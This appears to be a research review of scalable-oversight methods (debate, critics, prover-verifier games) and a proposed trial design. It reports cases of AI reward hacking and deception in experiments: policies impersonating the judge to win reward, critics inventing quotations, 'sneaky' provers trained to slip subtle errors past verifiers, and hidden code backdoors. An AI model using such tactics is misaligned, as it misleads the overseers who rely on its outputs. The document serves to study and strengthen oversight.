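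The early experiments also varied optimization pressure by picking the best of four speeches while keeping the answers fixed. With one proposer and one critic on logic puzzles, this raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% and cut the false acceptance rate by 14.7 points. Consultancy accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with stories hidden from the judge, although here the judge could see the whole puzzle. On the programming tasks, however, better speeches slightly favored consultancy.

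The research group Arcadia Alignment went further by applying selection to the answers as well. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker Qwen model estimated the probability that each solution was correct, with or without a critique. The researchers could then calculate which solution best-of-N would select for different values of N, and separately vary the selection pressure on the critiques.

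On ten programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. When the judge also saw a critique, stronger selection made the solutions more accurate. Critiques also reduced this problem on mathematical proofs written in Lean. On an easier set of ARC puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without critiques, so there was no such failure to correct.

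Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary one. Results on individual programming problems suggest why. Critiques worked best when they contained a specific input on which the program failed. Stronger selection helped on problems where the critic could sometimes find such an input. On one problem where the critic never found one, selecting harder for persuasive critiques lowered accuracy.

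This experiment comes close to the theoretical case of a policy under increasing pressure against an evaluator with a fixed critic. In theory, accuracy should rise at first but eventually fall as selection favors errors the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment notes that some of the accuracy curves with a critic were beginning to bend downward at the highest pressure, where the results are also noisier. The main tests used model judges and only 28 problems, chosen because Sonnet usually failed them. The published results focus on accuracy, so they don't show how the false acceptance rate changed.

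Best-of-20 sampling applies only mild optimization pressure compared with a full training run. Gao and colleagues' work on reward models suggests that reinforcement learning follows a similar curve of approval and accuracy but goes further along it. A critic that prevents the decline in accuracy at N = 20 could therefore still fail during training.

Gao and colleagues' larger policy exploited a fixed reward model about as much as their smaller one did. The newer debate experiments don't settle whether this still holds for much stronger policies, because they changed the critic or opponent together with the policy. Khan and colleagues' consultancy experiment is a closer comparison, since it kept the judge fixed while varying the consultant. More persuasive consultants misled the judge more, but unlike an ordinary policy, they were instructed to defend wrong answers.

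### When the gap itself grows

Another approach is to measure directly how the success of oversight changes with the difference in strength between the overseer and the model it oversees. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with Elo ratings in four games, one of which was debate. It studied *nested oversight*, in which a model that has passed oversight helps oversee a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given Elo gap, but success declined in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

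An opponent that improves with the policy can keep a debate evenly matched, but the gap between the debaters and a fixed judge still grows, which qualifies the encouraging results for debate. Nested oversight adds intermediate models meant to keep each gap small, though errors can accumulate along the chain. For example, if each step had an independent 90% chance of success, three steps would all succeed only 73% of the time.

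## Experiments that train a model against an assisted judge

Most of the experiments so far compared models or picked the best of several outputs, without training any model on the verdicts. Training is a harder test because, as in the earlier worked example, it pushes the policy towards errors that get past the assistance. Over thousands of updates, a policy can start making errors it would almost never have made before training.

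A critic that trains alongside the policy might learn to expose the new errors, whereas a fixed critic can't adapt. The policy may also exploit weaknesses peculiar to the judge that rewarded it, so a full test needs a *held-out evaluator*, one that took no part in the training.

### Debaters trained by self-play

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 2 to argue for both answers to questions about a story hidden from the judge. They also trained the judge on correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 73% to 78%. The gain seems to have come from improving the judge, because stronger debaters made little difference to any given judge's accuracy.

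In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on existing debate transcripts, then in debates against itself, keeping the judge fixed. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. This self-play training favored the speech that left the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate, without using the correct answers.

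The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Before any of this training, the standard model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was wrong half the time. So the researchers fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts to make it less likely to accept wrong answers.

They also trained a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent, and compared several ways of presenting the arguments.

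| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training raised the share of cases in which the judge sided with the consultant from 36% to 50%, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

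These figures imply a large rise in false acceptance. If agreement rises by 14 points while accuracy stays the same, the judge must accept both correct and wrong positions 14 points more often. If accuracy stayed at the 68% average, the false acceptance rate rose from about 18% to 32%. In debate, one side always defends the wrong answer, and that side won 4 points less often after training.

The trained debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as they did before training, while the trained consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. Refutation seems to have contributed little, because the judge was just as accurate when neither side could reply to the other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training teaches a critic to expose flaws. The extra quotations may have helped mainly because the judge couldn't see the story, a limit that also applies to the earlier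 hidden-text debates.

Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Its judgments of which debaters were persuasive correlated closely with the original judge's (0.98), but its judgments of consultants correlated much less (0.51). The consultants may have learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge. This comparison covers only persuasiveness, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o accepted wrong answers.

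### Debate as a reward for solving problems

The debaters in that experiment defended answers the researchers assigned them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead trained a policy that chose its own answers. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) replaces the human ratings in RLHF with a model's verdicts.

The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved problems similar to those in a high-school mathematics competition. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic that argued against the solution. The judge gave eight verdicts each time. If six accepted the solution, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic shared weights and trained together,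 while the judge stayed fixed. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in comments it added to its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a run with a fifth of the training data, the policy's ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. The researchers suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses recur across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

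With the critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training on correct answers. The 2-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't stop training then.

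Some of that stability may come from other differences in how the two policies were trained. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so after the same number of steps the debate policy had been under less pressure to produce persuasive solutions. However, matches between earlier and later versions of the debaters suggest that both roles had mostly stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held up long after that. A baseline with the same learning rate and amount of solver training would make the comparison clearer.

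### What a stable judge can hide

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for verdicts unrelated to correctness:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. MCC fell steadily in the baseline, while in debate it stayed level for much longer.

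A judge's false acceptance rate can change while its MCC stays about the same. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct. One judge accepts 70 correct solutions and 10 wrong ones, and another accepts 56 correct solutions and 2 wrong ones. Both have an MCC of about 0.58, but the first accepts 40% of the wrong solutions and the second only 8%. During debate training, the critic could make the judge reject more solutions, both correct and wrong, with little change in MCC.

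The problems behind this measure were new, but the judge that gave the verdicts had also supplied the reward. Checking final answers showed that accuracy held up, but about a quarter of the answers were still wrong at the peak. Nobody tested whether a different judge, or a person, would have found those errors more convincing than before. Kenton and colleagues read some late solutions and found that the impersonation had disappeared, but the policy still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

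### The critic's own errors

The critic in this kind of debate gets a reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

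Even with the limits, the critic went from conceding often early in training to conceding rarely later. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also raised trivial objections, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this.

The critic did more damage when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. The weakened judge's reliability fell more slowly when the solver could reply than with a critique alone, but a reply made no difference with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues saw almost no benefit from rebuttals without training and left open whether rebuttals help during training, but the result with the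 weakened judge suggests that they can.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, yet the solver still became about as accurate as in an ordinary debate. Apparently, the solver could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. Prompting induces only a mild form of misalignment, though, and a policy that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to correct.

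Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent project with a smaller policy and easier problems. Its solver became more accurate, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Easy problems limit what such an experiment can show about the solver's errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studies judges that have no reference answers and shows that approval can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. If a policy is right 95% of the time, its approval can therefore be at most 5 percentage points higher than its accuracy, however persuasive its errors are.

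### Does the critic have to train too?

In theory, a fixed critic can't stop the aided false acceptance rate from rising under optimization. Preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues fit this, since debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. They concluded that training the critic alongside the policy is essential. The evidence is limited, because they give few details of these runs and the fixed critics may have been worse at the task from the start.

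A second experiment tested how much the critic could improve. The researchers kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when its reward depended on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A stronger critic may therefore recognize an error and still fail to get the judge to reject it. The share of otherwise accepted errors that survive assistance (m) would then stay high.

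### Training solutions to be checkable

A policy can also help the evaluator by writing solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the *prover*, against a much smaller one, the *verifier*, on grade-school mathematics. People who later judged the solutions received no critique, so this method helps by changing the solution itself.

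Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct, from labeled examples that included the provers' output in earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained in two roles. As the *helpful* prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. As the *sneaky* prover, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

The sneaky prover's most convincing errors then became training examples for the next verifier. Both models started each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changed between rounds. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find errors that fooled the verifier.

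For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover with a reward that depended only on getting the right answer, not on whether anyone could follow the solution. Its solutions grew longer, included several approaches to the same problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions, giving them 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They left out four people who did no better than chance and collected almost 16,000 verdicts. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions. The sample excluded problems that a prover always got right or always got wrong.

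| Training | Accuracy of the solutions | How well people judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Lowest | Well |
| Correct answers only | Highest | Nearly twice as many mistakes |
| Helpful prover, after all rounds | In between | About as well as for the starting model |

The figure for mistakes comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work. It also reports that the helpful prover kept about half of the gain in accuracy. The researchers call the lost half a *legibility tax*. When the prover was trained only to give correct answers, people's accuracy fell most on problems it couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

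This result complicates the lesson from Wen and colleagues' control experiment, in which training on full tests left evaluators better calibrated about programs. An accurate reward removes the incentive to mislead, but with enough optimization the answers can still become harder to check. People's accuracy also fell both because they accepted wrong solutions and because they rejected correct ones.

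### Errors from the sneaky prover

The sneaky prover's solutions show what errors look like after training selects them to get past a checker. One early solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A later solution, to a problem about two people sharing the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, is clear and well organized, but it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons of paint instead of three, so each person pays $100 instead of $75.

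In a pilot study, ten people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. The researchers call the study potentially flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice can't, since it should have made people better at the task. If the decline is real, errors selected to fool a small model also became harder for people to detect.

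The helpful prover doesn't have this incentive, because its reward favors correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version closer to RLHF, rewarding the prover only with the verifier's score. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then taught the next verifier to recognize the resulting errors. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and against some verifiers it eventually didn't collapse within 8,000 training steps. But people in the same pilot study became no better at judging the solutions. Retraining a verifier can therefore make its score harder to exploit without making errors easier for people to see.

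The method's success also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier's training compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily. Poorly chosen training settings may explain some of these failures.

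### Avoiding the loss of accuracy

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) separates finding an answer from explaining it. One model, the *solver*, trains only on correctness. A second, the *translator*, must rewrite the solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator plays against them, and the verifier retrains in each round.

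On grade-school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A prover trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' reached only 22.3%. The translator therefore avoids this loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found its solutions easier to judge.

The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, which are 43% of the total. In principle, the verifier should learn to reject them. The reward penalizes the translator for making a wrong answer more convincing than in its other attempts, but penalizes it even more for making the answer less convincing. The training may therefore do little to discourage persuasive write-ups of wrong answers.

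### Critiques filtered by correct answers

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use critiques to train a strong model directly, with no judge to persuade. The strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. They keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique seems relevant. They then train the strong model to respond as it would have with the critique, but without seeing it.

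On a set of science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the training data, then fell to 39.3% after ten. On an instruction-following test, it rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. The 42.7% and 68.7% figures come from the best point in each run, chosen by its score on the same test, so they probably overstate the gain.

The critic wrote new critiques as the policy changed but was not trained itself. This worked because the filter removed any critique that led to a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues present weak critics as a way to supervise models when reliable labels are unavailable, but their filter needs reliable labels, so the experiment doesn't test that case. Without known answers, some critiques that led to convincing errors would pass the filter, and the policy would learn from them.

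### Who checked the trained models

The experiments differ in what adapted during training and in who judged the results.

| Study | What adapted along with the policy | Correct answers used in training | Final evaluator | Signs of new undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | The opposing debater | No | The training judge, with GPT-4o for persuasiveness | More accepted errors in consultancy, fewer in debate |
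| Kenton and colleagues | The critic | No | The training judge and an answer checker | Many without the critic, some shortcuts with it |
| Kirchner and colleagues | The verifier | Yes | People without assistance | Subtler errors from the sneaky prover |
| Kim and Lee | The verifier | Yes | An answer checker | Not measured |
| Jin and colleagues | The critiques, but not the critic | Yes | An answer checker | Not measured |

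None of these experiments reports how often a held-out evaluator, using the same assistance as in training, accepted the trained policy's wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues come closest on human evaluation, but the people in their study judged without assistance and the training relied on known answers. No person judged the result in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which comes closest on training without known answers.

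## How to design a trial that measures whether assistance keeps up

A trial that fills this gap has to vary four things:

- policy strength, for example three sizes of model from one family
- optimization pressure, for example none, moderate and heavy
- whether the people whose ratings train the policy have assistance
- whether the people who judge the finished policy have assistance

Each model size has five policies: the starting policy and four others trained moderately or heavily, with or without assistance. Three sizes make 15 policies, and judging each policy with and without assistance gives 30 groups of verdicts, or *cells*.

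| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One policy, judged with and without assistance | Does assistance help with this policy's errors? |
| Starting policies of different sizes, judged without assistance | Do stronger models make more convincing errors? |
| Starting policies of different sizes, judged with assistance | Does assistance keep up with policy strength? |
| Policies trained without assistance at rising pressure, judged with it | Does assistance keep up when used only as a final check? |
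| Policies trained with assistance at rising pressure, judged with it | Does assistance keep up when training selects for errors that get past it? |
| Policies trained with and without assistance, judged the same way | Does assistance during training produce a better policy? |

Human verdicts in all 30 cells would be very expensive, so one compromise is to use model evaluators in every cell and people in 12. Those 12 would cover the smallest and largest models at three points (before training, after heavy training without assistance, and after heavy training with it), judged both ways. Researchers could use the model verdicts to decide where to add more human ones, but not to replace them, because people and model judges have reacted differently to debate.

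The two kinds of training should differ only in the assistance. They should use the same number of human ratings, because Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data as well as on optimization pressure. In the assisted runs, the reward model should also receive a critique of each new answer, as the evaluators did, because otherwise its scores can't reflect what the critic found.

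### A fixed or a growing assistant

A trial with a fixed critic shows how long that critic remains useful as the policy improves. If the critic is instead a copy of the policy, the trial shows whether the critic's improvement keeps up with the policy's. Pairing every critic with every policy separates the effect of a better critic from that of a better policy. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for automated checking, in which each of 15 models checked solutions from all 15.

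Whether the overseer keeps up with the model it oversees probably depends on the task. Engels and colleagues fitted separate lines for how each one's skill changes with general ability. When models hid backdoors in code, the attackers' skill rose faster with general ability than the inspectors' did. In debates on one set of questions, the judges improved with general ability while the debaters' success stayed flat. A trial should therefore include at least two kinds of task.

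The heavy-pressure runs should also come in two versions, one with the critic trained alongside the policy and one with a fixed critic, because training them together may matter a great deal.

### Ways to raise strength and pressure

| Method | What it changes | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Which of the policy's answers evaluators see | Selects among existing kinds of error and applies only mild pressure |
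| More training steps | The policy itself | Accuracy, length and style change too |
| Greater distance from the starting point | How far the policy has moved | Some movement has nothing to do with the reward |
| Larger model | Knowledge, reasoning and fluency together | The remaining errors may fall on harder questions |
| Instructions to deceive | What the model is trying to do | Results also depend on how well it follows the instruction |

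Best-of-N takes the least compute and gives the cleanest comparison, because researchers can reuse one pool of answers for every value of N. The usual formula gives distances of about 0.6, 1.8 and 3.2 for N = 4, 16 and 64. But *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites recent proofs that the formula is only an upper bound. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, selection can't move it further than ln 2, or about 0.7, however large N is.

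Training is more realistic but harder to measure. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, distance grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps. Doubling the steps therefore roughly quadruples the distance, so researchers should save versions of the policy at planned distances as well as planned steps. They should also keep the KL penalty the same in every run. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

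Distance works as a scale within one training method. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning by the reward model's score, on which the two methods looked more alike. The score can't be used to compare training with and without assistance, because each uses a different reward model and the scores have no common scale. For that comparison, researchers should plot the error rates once against steps and once against distance, and check whether both plots lead to the same conclusion.

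Model size is only a rough measure of policy strength, so researchers should also measure accuracy on unrelated tests. Chatbot Arena ratings, which Engels and colleagues used to measure general ability, would be a poor choice here because they are already based on human approval.

A model told to defend wrong answers as convincingly as possible can serve as a rough upper bound on deception. The bound is only rough because consultants have misled judges more often with wrong answers they chose themselves than with assigned ones. A trial should also check that each intended error really is an error before counting whether evaluators caught it. In the backdoor game, stronger models did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot.

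### Which errors to compare

The trial should test the assistance on each policy's own errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss those a particular model tends to make.

Comparing all of a weak policy's errors with all of a strong one's can be misleading. Suppose a weak policy fails on 40 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and evaluators accept 20% of its errors on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. They accept 18 of the 60 errors, or 30%. If a stronger policy fails only on the same 20 hard questions, and its errors there are just as convincing, the false acceptance rate rises to 50%.

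Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only questions that both policies got wrong. In this example, the matched rate would be 50% for both policies. But matching leaves out the easy questions, where the weaker policy made most of its errors. If a critic helps mainly on easy questions, matching understates how much the critic helps with the weaker policy. As the stronger policy improves, the matched set shrinks and becomes less typical of what either policy gets wrong.

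Sampling several answers to each question keeps more questions in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers per question from each model and measured how well evaluators caught errors on questions where every model had failed at least once. But an error a strong model makes once in 64 attempts can then count as much as one it makes nearly every time. Weighting each question by how often the model fails on it gives a better estimate of what users would encounter.

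In one set of experiments, the strength of the model that made the errors affected how many evaluators caught more than the difficulty of the questions did. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen evaluator accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 83% of those from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Shared blind spots may explain part of this gap, since the evaluator and the stronger model came from the same family. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many errors evaluators caught, though they rejected more correct answers to hard questions.

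People may respond differently to difficulty, so a trial should report the false acceptance rate for all errors, for matched errors and within bands of difficulty. Researchers should set those bands using models outside the trial, because otherwise the policies being tested would affect which questions count as hard.

### Gold labels the policy can't exploit

Researchers must keep gold labels out of training, except in control runs that use true correctness. For programs, they can write additional tests after training ends. For questions, experts with the full evidence and no time limit can check a random sample of the labels.

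A model is a risky source of gold labels. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one model used to check mathematical answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Some models accept a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer. A policy under enough optimization pressure could find similar weaknesses, and the trial would count its errors as correct answers.

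A small, constant rate of labeling mistakes can make evaluators seem to accept more errors as the policy improves. Suppose the gold labels mark 2% of correct answers as wrong, and evaluators accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The measured false acceptance rate is then 31% for a policy that is right half the time and 39% for one that is right 90% of the time, because mislabeled correct answers make up a larger share of the stronger policy's apparent errors. The labeling mistakes cause this entire 8-point rise, so researchers should have experts recheck the strongest policies' answers that evaluators accepted but the gold labels mark as wrong.

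### Reporting the rates together

Every cell needs a false acceptance rate, a false rejection rate (the share of correct answers that evaluators reject) and an accepted-error share. A critic that simply makes evaluators suspicious will lower the false acceptance rate and the accepted-error share but raise the false rejection rate. To help detect this, researchers can record evaluators' confidence as well as their verdicts, then check whether unaided evaluators would have done just as well with a stricter threshold for acceptance.

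The trial should also compare evaluators with someone who accepts every answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on which a model was right 75% of the time. After consulting the model, they were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Accepting everything becomes harder to beat as policies improve. If 90% of answers are correct, an evaluator who accepts 40% of the wrong answers and rejects 15% of the correct ones is right only 82.5% of the time. That evaluator is still more useful for training, because a policy can't learn from identical verdicts on every answer.

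### The people who judge

The final evaluators shouldn't include anyone whose ratings trained the policy. If they use the same critic as in training, the result shows whether the policy has learned to get errors past new people who rely on that critic. A second group with a different critic would show whether those errors exploit weaknesses peculiar to the first critic. Adding several automated judges is less informative than adding the same number of independent ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes nine leading models that together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

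Assistance takes time to read, so the assisted and unaided groups should have the same total time. The trial needs at least two time limits, because a critique that helps someone with three minutes may add nothing for someone with fifteen. Giving another unaided group extra time would show whether the critique helps more than the extra time does.

The payment scheme should reward honest confidence, which Wen and colleagues' scheme for programs did not. A simple alternative is

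payment = $4 − $4 × (outcome − stated probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being correct expects to earn $3.04 for saying 60% and $2.40 for saying 100%. Evaluators should also separately accept or reject each answer, so that "unsure" doesn't automatically count as caution.

Better pay may not change behavior much. Recchia and colleagues told half of their participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on accuracy. However, the bonus depended on whether a model improved by imitating a participant's questioning strategy, so it was only loosely connected to the participant's own answers.

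Evaluators may also get better at finding errors during a trial, or notice that a strong policy is usually right and stop looking for them. To limit these effects, each person should see a question only once, receive no feedback during the main test and judge items in random order. The main comparison should use the same mix of correct and wrong answers for every policy. A smaller comparison should use each policy's natural mix, because people tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare.

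Selecting evaluators by their accuracy against gold labels would use information that developers may not have in practice. Khan and colleagues instead selected people by how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. Selecting for agreement can favor people who share blind spots, so the trial should keep some unselected evaluators for comparison.

### How many judgements the trial needs

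A standard approximation for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives 80% *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a false acceptance rate of 48% from one of 38%:

n = 7.84 × (0.48 × 0.52 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.4852 / 0.01 ≈ 380

The trial would need about 380 judged errors in each group, or 760 in total.

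Comparing two benefits takes more data. Suppose assistance lowers false acceptance from 30% to 20% for a weak policy but leaves it at 48% for a strong one. The difference between the benefits is again 10 points, but all four rates add uncertainty:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.2496 + 0.2496) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.8692 / 0.01 ≈ 680

That is about 680 errors in each of four cells, or 2,720 in total.

The main test should compare aided rates across policies, with the difference between benefits as a secondary result, because a shrinking benefit isn't the same as failing to keep up. Assistance can fall behind even when its benefit stays the same. In this example, the aided rate rises from 20% to 48%, and detecting that rise would take only about 41 errors per cell.

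Showing that the aided rate hasn't risen takes more data. If the true rate is 25% for both policies, ruling out a rise of 5 points takes about 7.84 × 0.375 / 0.05² ≈ 1,180 errors per policy. A smaller trial could easily find no significant rise just because it had too little data. Elasky and colleagues handled this well. For the two pairs of models where debate showed no benefit over consultancy, they concluded only that any benefit was no larger than about 3 to 5 points, since their data could not reliably detect a smaller one.

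These figures treat every judgement as independent, which is too optimistic when each person makes many. A common correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judged errors per person in a cell, and ρ is the correlation between one person's verdicts. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so 680 errors become about 1,330. If half of the answers people see are correct, each cell needs about 2,650 verdicts, and the four cells together need 10,600. That would take about 530 hours at three minutes per verdict, or 1,770 hours at ten. Wen and colleagues' human study took 150 hours, and Khan and colleagues' took more than a thousand.

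The trial can be smaller if each person judges different questions in several cells, because some of the differences between people cancel out. Elasky and colleagues also kept the policy's answers the same when comparing forms of assistance, and estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks. A human trial should resample both tasks and people.

More verdicts on one training run can't show whether a second run would produce an equally misleading policy. Researchers should therefore repeat the most important runs with different random seeds, even if this leaves fewer verdicts for each run.

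Trial designers should also test the planned analysis on simulated data. Recchia and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, but some of their fuller statistical models did not produce reliable estimates, so they reported simpler versions as well.

### Checks on the training

The analysis by Chandna and colleagues shows why a trial should verify its training setup before anyone judges the results:

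- Researchers should save and publish examples of the exact text that the policy, reward model, critic and evaluators receive. They should report how often the software shortens that text, and have people check whether the questions are still answerable.
- They should count how often the policy gives each answer letter, before and after training, and repeat some questions with the options swapped.
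- They should count unfinished answers separately, because these are easy to reject and training may make them rarer.
- Before training begins, they should test whether the reward model scores correct answers above wrong ones on new questions. If it can't, the trial is testing a reward with little connection to correctness.
- They should train one version on true correctness. If its accuracy doesn't improve, the task or the training code may be at fault.

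A successful training run that rewards true correctness doesn't prove that the setup is sound. Accuracy improved in Wen and colleagues' version of this control, even though their main question-answering runs cut most of each story. A second control could reward human approval only when the answer is correct, so that the policy still learns to explain itself but earns no reward for a convincing error.

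If a check fails, researchers should change one thing at a time, so that they can tell which change mattered.

### Decision rules

The trial can test whether assistance keeps up only if errors become harder for unaided evaluators to catch. A reasonable requirement is that the unaided false acceptance rate rises by at least 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels. The rules below use a margin of 5 percentage points for the aided rate. Both numbers are choices that researchers should fix before collecting data.

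| Conclusion | Required result |
|---|---|
| Assistance keeps up | At every level, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in aided false acceptance lies below 5 points, and so does the interval for the rise in false rejection |
| Assistance falls behind | At the highest level, the interval for aided false acceptance lies above 5 points, and the rise is steady across levels |
| Assistance holds up to a limit | The rise stays below 5 points at lower levels, then exceeds 5 points at higher ones |
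| Inconclusive | Any other result |

Researchers should apply these rules separately to policy strength and optimization pressure, since assistance could keep up with one but not the other. They should also report the accepted-error share alongside the conclusion, since that share can shrink even as assistance falls behind.

Three levels are too few to tell a steady rise from a sudden one. A trial that looks for a limit needs at least two levels on each side of it, and preferably more. Engels and colleagues faced a similar problem when deciding whether a model's skill had plateaued, and used a criterion that favors a more complicated curve only if it fits sufficiently better. Chance variation can make an ordinary rise look sudden, so researchers should confirm any apparent limit with new questions and evaluators.

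They could also use the aided false acceptance rates at lower levels of pressure to predict the rate at the highest level before measuring it. Gao and colleagues took this approach with best-of-N sampling, using results for up to 1,000 samples to predict those for 60,000. If the measured rate is well above the prediction, success at lower levels is a poor guide to how the assistance will perform under greater pressure.
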